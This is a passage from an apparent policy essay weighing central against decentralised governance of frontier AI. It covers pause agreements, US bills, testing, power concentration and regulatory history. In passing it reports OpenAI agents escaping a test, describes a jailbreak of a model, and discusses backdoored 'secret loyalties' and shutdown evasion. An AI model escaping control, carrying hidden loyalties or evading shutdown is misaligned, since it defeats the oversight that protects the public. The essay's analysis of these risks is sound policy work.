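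### When competitors agree to wait

The companies could try to solve the problem themselves. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out a scheme for frontier developers to pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities. In an expert survey it cites, 93% of 51 respondents agreed that companies should pause development if a model's capabilities were dangerous enough. The New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in September asking the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties can verify. The letter presents this as a stopgap, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

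But antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. If five companies postponed their next models by a year, they could keep selling their current ones without fear that a rival would release something better, and they could probably charge more. A sixth company that was about to catch up would have to join the pause or look reckless. Outsiders couldn't tell from the delay whether the five had acted out of fear or greed, and both might well have played a part.

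A public authority could approve an agreement about safety, forbid any agreement about prices and decide when the pause ends. This is one of the better arguments for having such an authority, but it holds only if the companies don't write the authority's rules, since otherwise the government would be enforcing their cartel.

### The authorities proposed in Washington

The strongest proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set up rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison,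 and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This covers what most people call AGI, so the permanent ban would start well before machines became much smarter than people.

On 3 September, Sanders' office gave his reasons. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology got ahead of their safeguards, and claims that none had taken meaningful steps to honour this. The claim is unfair to Anthropic, given what it did in April. But Sanders has a point about relying on promises, because a company that stops while its rivals continue falls behind in the race.

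His pause covers development, where the race happens, and applies to every American company at once. It also gives a lot of power to whoever sets up the agency. A president who disliked AI could take years to open it, while one who disliked regulation could open it quickly with weak rules. Making it an independent commission might not help. Gadinis writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter in June.

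In *AI for the People*, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) calls for a new social contract under which AI serves humanity instead of the profits of a "billionaire class". His worry is separate from racing, since a race towards disaster is bad for the billionaires too, and it would remain even if the companies learned to cooperate.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune wants much less than Sanders does. Gadinis describes Thune's plan as an office that could block a model's release. Thune himself said that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" but urged a "light touch" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*).

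He was negotiating the bill in September with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty of care to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test the models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The senators had not yet published a text, and Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". Klobuchar made it a condition that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

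Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give similar emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a company to slow or shut down a system after consulting other officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The ordinary penalty is up to $2 million a day. That is more than the lowest-earning system covered makes in a day, about $1.4 million, but a company whose system earned ten times as much could pay the penalty and keep running it. The penalty rises to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

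Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, yet the bill apparently wouldn't have covered that attack. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. It also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to CNA, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and could do so only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. No other federal body could suspend it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that these are high thresholds in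 a bill written by a company it would regulate. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Under all these emergency powers, the government has to find a danger before it can act. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* instead proposes that every frontier model need a government licence, based on audits by approved independent firms, whether or not the government has found a danger. Licensing is better suited to a race, because every company knows that its rivals must pass the same check. But it is a greater burden if the danger turns out to be imaginary, because safe models have to wait too.

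None of this is likely to become law without Trump's agreement. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need 290 and 67 to override a veto if every member voted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies some openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

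### Rivals in other countries

Now suppose that company A is American, company B is Chinese and both are rushing. If an American authority forces A to be careful, the chance of disaster falls from 36% to 20%. A's average payoff also falls, from 32 to 16, while B's doubles from 32 to 64. The whole world is safer, but the United States alone bears the loss. Thune's remark that "we are in a race with China" is therefore a serious objection even for people who accept everything else in the argument.

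A national authority could also make the race more hostile. For five fully informed companies in two countries, with μ = 2 and enmity e = 0.5, the racing model gives a 45% chance of disaster. If each government makes its companies act as one team, the risk falls to 23%. But if the two teams race as national champions and enmity doubles to e = 1, the risk is 42%, almost as high as with five separate companies.

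Supporters of a pause usually reply that the authority should be a step towards an international agreement. Fithian wants the United States to stop training new frontier models at once and negotiate with China. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told critics that China is worried too and that giving up on international policy early is "a loser attitude". This is more of a hope than evidence, but a government that can't stop its own companies has little to offer in such a negotiation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers domestic proposals, and it appeared soon after the same writers published an ambitious international plan. Sanders and Casar also want agreements, but they would add export controls, which could slow a rival but also make it more hostile.

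### One tester or several

Centralised testing can save money whether or not companies are racing. Suppose it costs $10 million to develop a good test for biological weapons risks and $1 million to run it on a model. Five companies that each develop and run their own version would spend $55 million in total. One tester serving all five would spend $15 million and could compare their models directly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

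However, a shared tester doesn't have to be a government or the only tester. In the spring of 2026 the nonprofit METR spent a month with unreleased models from four companies, according to Gadinis. The government does have classified knowledge that a nonprofit lacks, which matters a lot for weapons but much less for questions such as whether a model obeys its instructions.

A sole tester can also become a bottleneck. The Institute for Security and Technology examines a framework that requires federal testing before release but lets a developer release a model if the testers miss their deadline. If five companies each released four major models a year and a thorough test took a team six weeks, the tests would require 120 weeks of work a year, or at least three teams. With only one team, more than half the models would reach the public without a finished test.

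When developers share a tester, its mistakes can also affect all of them, as four developers found when tests overseen by the security firm Irregular led to hacking incidents. But separate testers aren't automatically safer. If five companies' models have the same hidden flaw and any one tester has a 10% chance of missing it, a single shared tester has a 10% chance of passing all five models. With five independent testers, one for each company, there is a 41% chance that at least one flawed model passes, which is worse if one is enough to cause a catastrophe.

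The comparison reverses if the testers share what they find. The flaw then escapes only if all five miss it, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening if their errors are independent. A central authority could require this exchange without doing the testing itself. The companies would have a reason to resist, because reporting a flaw in one company's model may also reveal to its rivals how the model works and how far ahead it is.

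## The argument from concentrated power

A central authority that can make any AI company wait could use that power to approve its friends' models and delay its critics'. It could also exploit the secrets it learns from all the companies. The leaders of a single national project would have even more power, since they would control the most capable AI. People who make this argument often agree that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they consider a permanent dictatorship a catastrophe too.

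Governments have always been able to abuse central powers, but advanced AI could remove one of the oldest checks on that abuse, the need for many people to cooperate. Someone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers, police officers, clerks and engineers, and any of them may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Suppose that a plot needs 100 people and that each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes it is 99.4%. If AI does the work of 95 of them, the chance falls to 23%. Real people influence one another, and a plot can succeed after it becomes public, so the numbers are only an illustration. The plotters would also have less to fear from a mutiny if machines did most of the work and had not been trained to refuse.

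The argument consists of four claims. Some of the people who might run a centre would use it for themselves. AI could replace the people whose refusal would otherwise stop them. Courts and legislatures would be too weak to make up for the loss of that check. Power would be more widely spread without the centre.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) applies this reasoning to the most extreme form of centralisation, in which the US government merges all Western AGI projects or closes all but the leading one. The paper, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, treats "Western" as practically the same as American. It compares one project with several on racing, concentration of power and the security of model weights.

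In the racing model, a single project brings a large gain because it would have no Western competitors. Davidson and Hadshar expect a smaller gain, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. A monopoly would also lose the reasons competitors have to examine one another's systems, publish safety research and build AI that customers trust.

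Merging American AI projects into one could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. Pooling all the computing power of American companies might lengthen it, and a country with a two-year lead can spend one of those years on safety and still be ahead. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy might also use up the time gained. Even with a long lead, a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause at the crucial moment.

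Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best AI widely, which would leave everyone else weaker relative to it. It would also be closer to the government, because a president could give one project far more attention than each of five.

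Designing the project well could reduce these problems. For example, the law could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or forbid the project to lobby politicians. Davidson and Hadshar think such rules would be less reliable than competition. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to its rivals, but a monopoly that wants to do so only has to get the rule changed.

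The third factor, the security of model weights, is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection, but it would be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. It might also employ more people than the companies it replaced. If the government merged three laboratories of 100 people each and expanded the project to 1,000, spies would have more people to bribe.

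A commenter on the paper argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. If an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project and a 33% chance of stealing them from each of three smaller ones, the chance of at least one theft from the three is 70%. The three would be as safe as the single project only if the attacker's chance against each were below about 21%. The reply was that each project only needs to be secure enough for the risks involved, and that the government could probably protect between two and five of them to a high standard.

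Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they are very uncertain. They would change their minds if security were possible only with a single project, if regulation couldn't restrain competing companies, or if someone designed convincing limits on a monopoly. They also put the risk from AI that escapes human control at under 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

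### Would one safe project be enough?

The main objection in the comments was that every additional AGI project is another chance of disaster. A reply compared a single project that has a 40% chance of making its AI safe with five projects, two of which succeed in doing so. The five projects will certainly produce some unsafe AI, but they will also produce two safe systems to defend against it. If the safe systems have more than a 40% chance of containing the unsafe ones, five projects are the better choice.

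People who expect attack to remain easier than defence will therefore prefer one project, unless they fear its owner more. The commenter who raised the objection is one of them. A defender of the paper thought one responsible laboratory could change everything by sharing a solution or by proving how dangerous ordinary training methods are. The defender's side later became more worried about racing and concluded that two projects are probably better than one, and also better than six.

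Another commenter expected centralisation to slow AI down massively and counted this in its favour, because it would leave more time for safety research. Someone else thought the argument about numbers hardly mattered while Trump was in office, because he would put the project under someone who didn't understand the dangers.

### How a small group could use AI to take power

Davidson and Hadshar identify three ways a single project would make a coup easier. The project could keep its most advanced systems to itself, since no competitor would have anything similar and it would face no market pressure to sell them. Its close ties to the government would leave fewer independent institutions to resist. Its leaders could also more easily give the AI secret loyalties, which are hidden biases towards the interests of its developers or some other small group.

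An AI secretly loyal to a group might give the whole government sound advice on most subjects but slant it whenever that group's interests were at stake. It might also have a backdoor, so that it refused illegal orders from everybody except the people who knew the right phrase. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that well-trained AI could replace officials who refuse illegal orders, because whoever trains the AI decides whom it will refuse.

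Having several projects makes a secret loyalty easier to discover, since rivals have the skill and the motive to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee discovery. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that fierce competition could also make secret loyalties easier to install, because a chief executive in a hurry has a good excuse for skipping internal checks.

They recommend reliable procedures for preventing secret loyalties, however many projects there are. To stop the leading project from getting too far ahead, they suggest outside oversight of how it trains and uses its AI, and a requirement to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Another option is to make it sell other projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Each buyer of the weights, however, would be another actor who could misuse the model or have it stolen.

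### Why a new AI agency couldn't easily be independent

A regulator that builds no AI is less dangerous than a project that does, but a president could still use it to reward and punish companies. The traditional American protection against this is a commission whose members the president can't dismiss over a disagreement. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed most of that protection.

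The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose chairman is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. The FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and the law let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of these grounds. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

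On 29 June 2026 the Court upheld his power to do this by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, that other officials exercise it on his behalf, and that he must therefore be able to dismiss them at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for the same agency.

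Gadinis's statement that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House is a reasonable prediction, but the ruling decides only the FTC's case. It leaves open the status of specialised courts and of bodies that exercise no executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), executive power includes making rules for private parties, judging cases against them within the agency and suing them in federal court. An AI commission that licensed models would almost certainly exercise executive power. One that only tested models and published the results might not, so Congress may still be able to protect its officials' jobs even if it can't do so for a licensing commission.

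On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct historical tradition. A new AI agency would have no such history, even if it borrowed the Federal Reserve's methods, as Clayton may want.

The majority would reject the idea that independence protects the public. In its view, voters know whom to blame when one elected president is responsible, while a commissioner who can't be removed is accountable to nobody or ends up serving Congress. This is a serious argument against letting unaccountable experts run an AI agency. It is a weaker answer to the fear of a coup, because a president who intends to stay in office whatever voters decide doesn't need to worry about their blame.

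The Congressional Research Service lists several ways in which Congress could still limit an agency's leaders, including rules that require a minimum attendance or more than a bare majority for decisions. Suppose a five-member AI commission has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to act. The president can paralyse the commission by firing the other two, because the remaining three can't act until the Senate confirms a fourth.

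The effect of paralysis depends on what the law requires. If the commission has to vote to block a model, a paralysed commission cannot block any. If every model needs a licence, a president could stop all releases by firing two commissioners. A Congress that fears presidential abuse might therefore prefer a power to block over licensing, even though licensing is better suited to a race.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

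The Commerce Department had already shown how much a president's officials can do to an AI company without a new regulator. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter forbidding it to let any foreign national, including those in the United States or on its own staff, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for everybody, including American customers, to be sure of complying.

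The letter gave no specific security concern. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use, and Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around those safeguards. A trusted partner had reported it, and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies that partner as Amazon. According to Anthropic, the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

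Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account is not neutral. But it did not claim its safeguards were perfect, and it argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt releases across the industry. The government never published evidence that would let outsiders judge whether this jailbreak was worse than usual.

The order's legal authority was also doubtful. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter covers military-intelligence uses by specified countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

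Even if that law covers AI models, the department still had to show that letting someone use a model exports it. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology or source code counts as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends questions and gets answers, without seeing the weights or the code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers (distillation). The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, because the same rules don't treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner as such an export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from the program to its source code.

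Lawyers disagreed about how weak the government's case was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

The dispute ended through negotiation. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

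Trump signed his order on voluntary pre-release access only ten days before the suspension. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises officials for bypassing this voluntary system and using the "least answerable instrument" they had. After the suspension, Anthropic had obligations that no statute contains and that its competitors didn't necessarily share.

### Was it an abuse of power?

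The administration had already been fighting Anthropic. In March, after contract talks with the Pentagon failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the government normally uses this label for firms linked to foreign adversaries and had apparently never before publicly applied it to an American company. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) describes "bad blood" between the two sides.

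This history makes it easier to believe that the June order had a political motive. The similar limits on who could use GPT-5.6 are evidence against that, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The power to pick customers would be very useful to a corrupt official, because early access is worth money. For example, a bank that gets the best AI for finding security flaws before its rivals do can repair its systems first.

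There is no good evidence that officials used these powers to enrich themselves or their friends. The more defensible criticism is that outsiders couldn't have told if they had, because the government acted by private letter, gave no detailed reasons and applied no published standard. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes such blunt measures to the lack of a trusted process for evaluating models and of proportionate remedies.

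The episode therefore supports the fear of central power but weakens it as an argument against an AI regulator, because the president could already use export controls, military contracts and informal pressure against companies without one. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a law would restrain the president only if it also closed off those existing routes, since otherwise he could ignore the process whenever he disliked the result.

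### If governments don't hold the power, companies may

Supporters of public authority reply that a few companies, whose leaders nobody elected, already control AI, so power would not be widely spread without a central authority. They argue that weakening the government would just free these companies from the only institution able to restrain them.

Rising development costs could make the industry even more concentrated. Suppose customers would pay 100 in total for AGI, however many companies supplied it. If each company has to spend 30 to develop it, three can share the market and still make a profit. If the cost rises to 60, only one can. Davidson and Hadshar think high costs will reduce the number of projects but not necessarily to one, partly because antitrust law discourages monopolies. They worry more that a company whose AI automates its own research could get so far ahead that nobody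 could challenge it.

Buterin fears governments more than companies because companies have no police or prisons. But this difference may shrink if AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, because a company with enough AI might be able to overpower a government that had fallen behind.

Buterin's mandatory diffusion, Davidson and Hadshar's remedies for a runaway company, and antitrust law all depend on public authority. This is a good answer to anyone who wants no public authority at all, but it doesn't justify a single national project, which would concentrate the power of several companies in one place.

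### Overseeing AI without building it

A central body that only oversees AI would still depend on other people to build and run the AI. Its defenders argue that its leaders could not use AI to replace everyone who might refuse to obey them, because the companies would hold the AI. Davidson and Hadshar accept much of this argument. They oppose a single AI project but suggest that several projects could be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

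A commenter objected that this is still centralisation, because one body would decide who may train what. The reply was that "centralised" in the paper means that only one project trains the underlying models, which is different from several projects needing permission. That distinction is fair, since a licensing body doesn't own the AI, but so is the objection, because a body that approves one company and refuses the others has created the single project that the paper warns against. A body that tests models but can't stop their training has much less opportunity to do this.

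### Can the law restrain a centre?

Courts and legislatures regularly restrain powerful bodies, so some people argue that law can provide the check that once came from people who refused to cooperate. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives this view some support. According to News Anyway, a federal judge paused the supply-chain designation with an injunction. But an appeals court refused to suspend it in a separate case, and in mid-June Forecast International still described it as in force. The Fable suspension lasted 18 days, and a company could lose the customers it sued to keep long before it won such a case.

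Congress can demand explanations, as members of both parties did six days after the Fable letter, but taking a power back is much harder than granting it. A simple majority can create an AI agency if the president signs the bill. If Congress later votes to weaken the agency, the president can veto that bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Justice Neil Gorsuch made this point about existing agencies in his opinion in *Slaughter*. With an expiry date, the agency would instead lose its powers unless Congress voted to renew them.

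Judges also depend on other people to carry out their orders. A president who defies a court today needs officials willing to defy it with him, and many would refuse. If AI did those officials' jobs and obeyed only the president, the court's ruling might have no effect. Legal limits are therefore most useful if legislatures impose them while governments still need many people, and if they specify whose orders a government's AI must refuse.

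## The argument from local knowledge, error and accountability

A central AI authority could govern badly even if nobody abused it. Honest officials might not know enough about how people use AI. They might also rely too heavily on the companies they regulate, or impose one mistaken rule on the whole country. This argument against centralisation doesn't depend on the risk of a coup, so it should also interest people who find that risk far-fetched.

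### What a central office can't know

The best-known version is the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). A planner can collect statistics, but much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which cargo ship is about to leave half empty. Statistics leave this out, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in ways that may matter. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices supply it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it without having to know why.

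The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose doctors on one hospital's night shift are so busy that they stop checking an AI's suggestions. The hospital may notice this within weeks, but a national office that tested the model on standard questions would not.

However, Hayek accepted that a group of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose the experts. Whether a model can help someone design a pathogen is mostly a scientific question. His argument is therefore much stronger against an authority that tells hospitals how to use AI than against one that tests models for dangerous abilities. His solution also depends on prices, and no market price reflects how much a developer's model endangers strangers. Liability, which Buterin prefers, would create something like that price, but only for harm that the developer could afford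 to pay for.

### Could AI give the centre that knowledge?

AI may itself weaken Hayek's objection. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that it can turn local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and that it lets the head office process far more data than people could. Companies had begun to do this by the 1980s, when the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples.

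Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a head office and N local managers. Coordination by the head office multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. Without the head office, the manager could produce only a share a of that value. The head office can keep track of K of the N local businesses. Central ownership is certainly more efficient if:

λ > (N/K) × [1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With ten shops and a = 0.2, a head office that can follow only five of them needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by about 2.5. If AI lets it follow all ten, a factor of about 1.24 is enough.

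If local knowledge can't be transferred, the same framework supports Hayek. A café manager who owns her shop has more reason to study the neighbourhood's tastes, because she would keep the benefit even if she fell out with the head office.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect local knowledge to keep an advantage in rare cases with little data, and where a distant controller would react too slowly. They also concede that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation, a description that fits the AI industry in 2026 fairly well. Their model is about companies, and a head office can see its own shops' sales, whereas a regulator has to get information from companies that may prefer to hide it. They also warn that centralising economic power can lead to centralised political power, so even if their answer to Hayek is right, it makes the fear of concentrated power more serious.

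### Farmers, fishers and foresters

Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share a resource, such as a fishery or an irrigation canal. Many economists expected each user to take too much unless the state took control or somebody owned the resource. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), drew on large studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world to challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do.

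She also reported that people in experiments take less from a shared resource when they can talk to one another, though game theory predicts that talk alone makes no difference. This gives some hope for the race between AI companies, which has a similar structure, although antitrust law limits what they may discuss.

Ostrom found many failures too. In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers describes what the lasting arrangements had in common. The people who used the resource made the rules and lived with the results. They monitored one another during their ordinary work, which took little extra effort and let them see which rules needed changing. They had several overlapping ways to enforce the rules, so one failure didn't ruin the system. Chalmers concludes that oncologists should have a large part in governing AI for cancer treatment, because they learn how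 well it works by using it.

A reader of his essay objected that Ostrom's communities both use a resource and want to preserve it, which isn't true of every profession. Taxi drivers, for example, might call a new technology unsafe because it threatens their jobs. Frontier developers differ even more from Ostrom's communities. A farmer who takes too much water soon has angry neighbours and may run out of water himself, but a company can profit from a model whose worst effects fall on people who never used it.

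Late in her career Ostrom applied her ideas to climate change, which is closer to AI in this respect because emissions harm people far away. She thought that cities, regions and countries should cut emissions in parallel instead of waiting for a global treaty, since they would try different methods and learn from the results. Early action by some reduces the damage from climate change because each tonne of emissions adds to it, but early action helps less against an AI disaster that a single careless developer could cause.

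### Capture, and mistakes that apply everywhere

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Cihon and colleagues point out that a single central body makes lobbying cheaper, because companies have only one place to lobby. They give the World Health Organization during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic as an example of undue corporate influence. But having many bodies can also favour rich companies, which can afford to send people to every meeting when small companies and charities can't.

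A regulator is especially easy to capture if its job includes helping the industry grow. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to Just Security, this is why Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975. The three AI bills before Congress would put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. This could recreate the same conflict of interest even if Congress did not tell the regulator itself to promote the industry.

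Another argument for decentralisation is that it makes honest mistakes easier to correct. Suppose that any regulator has a 20% chance of choosing a bad rule. With one national regulator, the whole country has a 20% chance of getting a bad rule. With five independent regional regulators, each person's chance is still 20%, but the chance that all five choose badly is only 0.03%. The regions with bad rules can then copy the others. Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* makes a similar argument about technology, where users and developers abandon approaches that fail.

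Copying works only if people can see that a rule has failed and can still change it afterwards. They can do both when a bad rule makes an AI tutor too expensive, but not when it lets a developer release a model that can start a pandemic. In that case, a single lax regulator is enough to harm everybody.

### Lessons from trade, climate and weapons

Cihon and colleagues looked for evidence in the history of international agreements. The table gives the cases that bear most directly on the choice.

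| Case | What happened | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World trade | World Trade Organization rules became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking them | A central body can make policy consistent, but may also discourage useful measures elsewhere |
| Ozone and climate | The ozone treaty encouraged industry to use hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, until governments amended it | Separate bodies can work against each other for decades |
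| Tariff negotiations | In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26%; from 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38% | Agreement takes much longer with more members and higher stakes |
| Paris climate agreement | Negotiators accepted weak legal duties so that the US president could join without the Senate | A body that includes everyone may have to ask little of them |
| Landmines | Frustrated campaigners left the existing forum and obtained a ban through a new treaty | An alternative forum can get around a deadlock |

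But the freedom to change forums mostly helps the powerful. Rich countries moved negotiations about intellectual property away from a United Nations body that was more sympathetic to poorer countries, first to a specialised agency and then to the World Trade Organization.

Separate bodies also sometimes coordinate without anyone in charge. Many regional and bilateral trade agreements came together in the World Trade Organization, but this took decades. If AI is changing as fast as both its developers and their critics believe, governments may not have that long.

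Cihon and colleagues worried most about locking in a bad central body, which they called "a fate worse than fragmentation". A public failure might make people lose faith in better proposals, and a body that survived without doing much could block them. A system of many bodies collapses only if all of them fail at once. They suggested governments could limit the damage by giving a new body an expiry date, renegotiating its rules at intervals or adding to its powers in stages.

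These lessons apply only partly to a national authority. Congress can pass a law without OpenAI's consent, so a national authority mostly avoids the problem of persuading members to join and much of the delay. A mistake could still last, because Congress rarely redesigns an agency.

### Did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stop nuclear power?

Opponents of an AI regulator often mention nuclear power. In their account, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made reactors so slow and expensive to build that the industry practically died, and a similar body would do the same to AI.

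According to AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, the NRC opened in 1975 and American orders for new reactors ended in 1979. The dates fit this story, but 1979 was also the year of the Three Mile Island accident, and AIER gives several other causes, some older than the NRC. In the 1960s manufacturers guaranteed the price of complete plants, lost money and stopped, which left owners and electricity customers with the risk. Government subsidies encouraged companies to try many different designs and ever larger plants, which contributed to cost overruns in the next decade. AIER also blames regulation by both the NRC and the Atomic Energy Commission before it.

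Roger Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* lists federal licensing, including a rule that makes the industry pay the NRC's costs, as one of seven factors behind the huge difference in construction costs between nuclear and gas plants. Faster licensing wouldn't have changed the price of gas, and Pielke notes that when gas is cheap, gas plants undercut almost everything else on the grid.

It would not have created customers either. American demand for electricity was flat for years until data centres began to increase it, according to a report quoted in PJ Media's *US Nuclear Industry Reaches Tipping Point as Government and Industry Gear Up* (2026). A company that does not expect its electricity sales to grow has little reason to build a large reactor, however helpful the regulator is.

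The current revival is also an imperfect test, because the White House has loosened control while the government is paying for growth. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* reports that orders in 2025 gave the president's budget office oversight of the NRC's rule-making and required shorter licensing timelines. Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How the Trump Administration Is Reshaping Nuclear Oversight* mentions financial support and an $80 billion deal with the reactor company Westinghouse. If many new reactors follow, it will be hard to separate the effect of lighter regulation from the effects of subsidies and data centres.

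The critics' best point is about the NRC's demand that plants keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". *The bad science behind expensive nuclear* (Chalmers) blames part of the cost of nuclear power on a dubious theory of radiation damage that came from work on fruit flies. Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) also recommends that the NRC reassess the demand. If the demand is a mistake, it affects every American reactor at once.

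The NRC probably made nuclear power more expensive, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main reason the industry stopped growing. The example is also more about the strictness of rules than about central regulation. France built 40 reactors in a decade with a state-owned electricity company, and fifty American state regulators enforcing the same radiation rule would hardly have made nuclear power cheaper. The lesson for AI is that technical standards should be easy to revise, which a central regulator could ensure if the law required regular reviews.

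### How large can an honest group be?

A centre might also govern badly because no single member matters much to it. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models this idea with a group whose members share a fixed cost, such as the cost of an organisation that monitors risks for all of them. One member leads and can cheat another for private gain, but the victim may find out and leave, and everyone who remains then pays a larger share.

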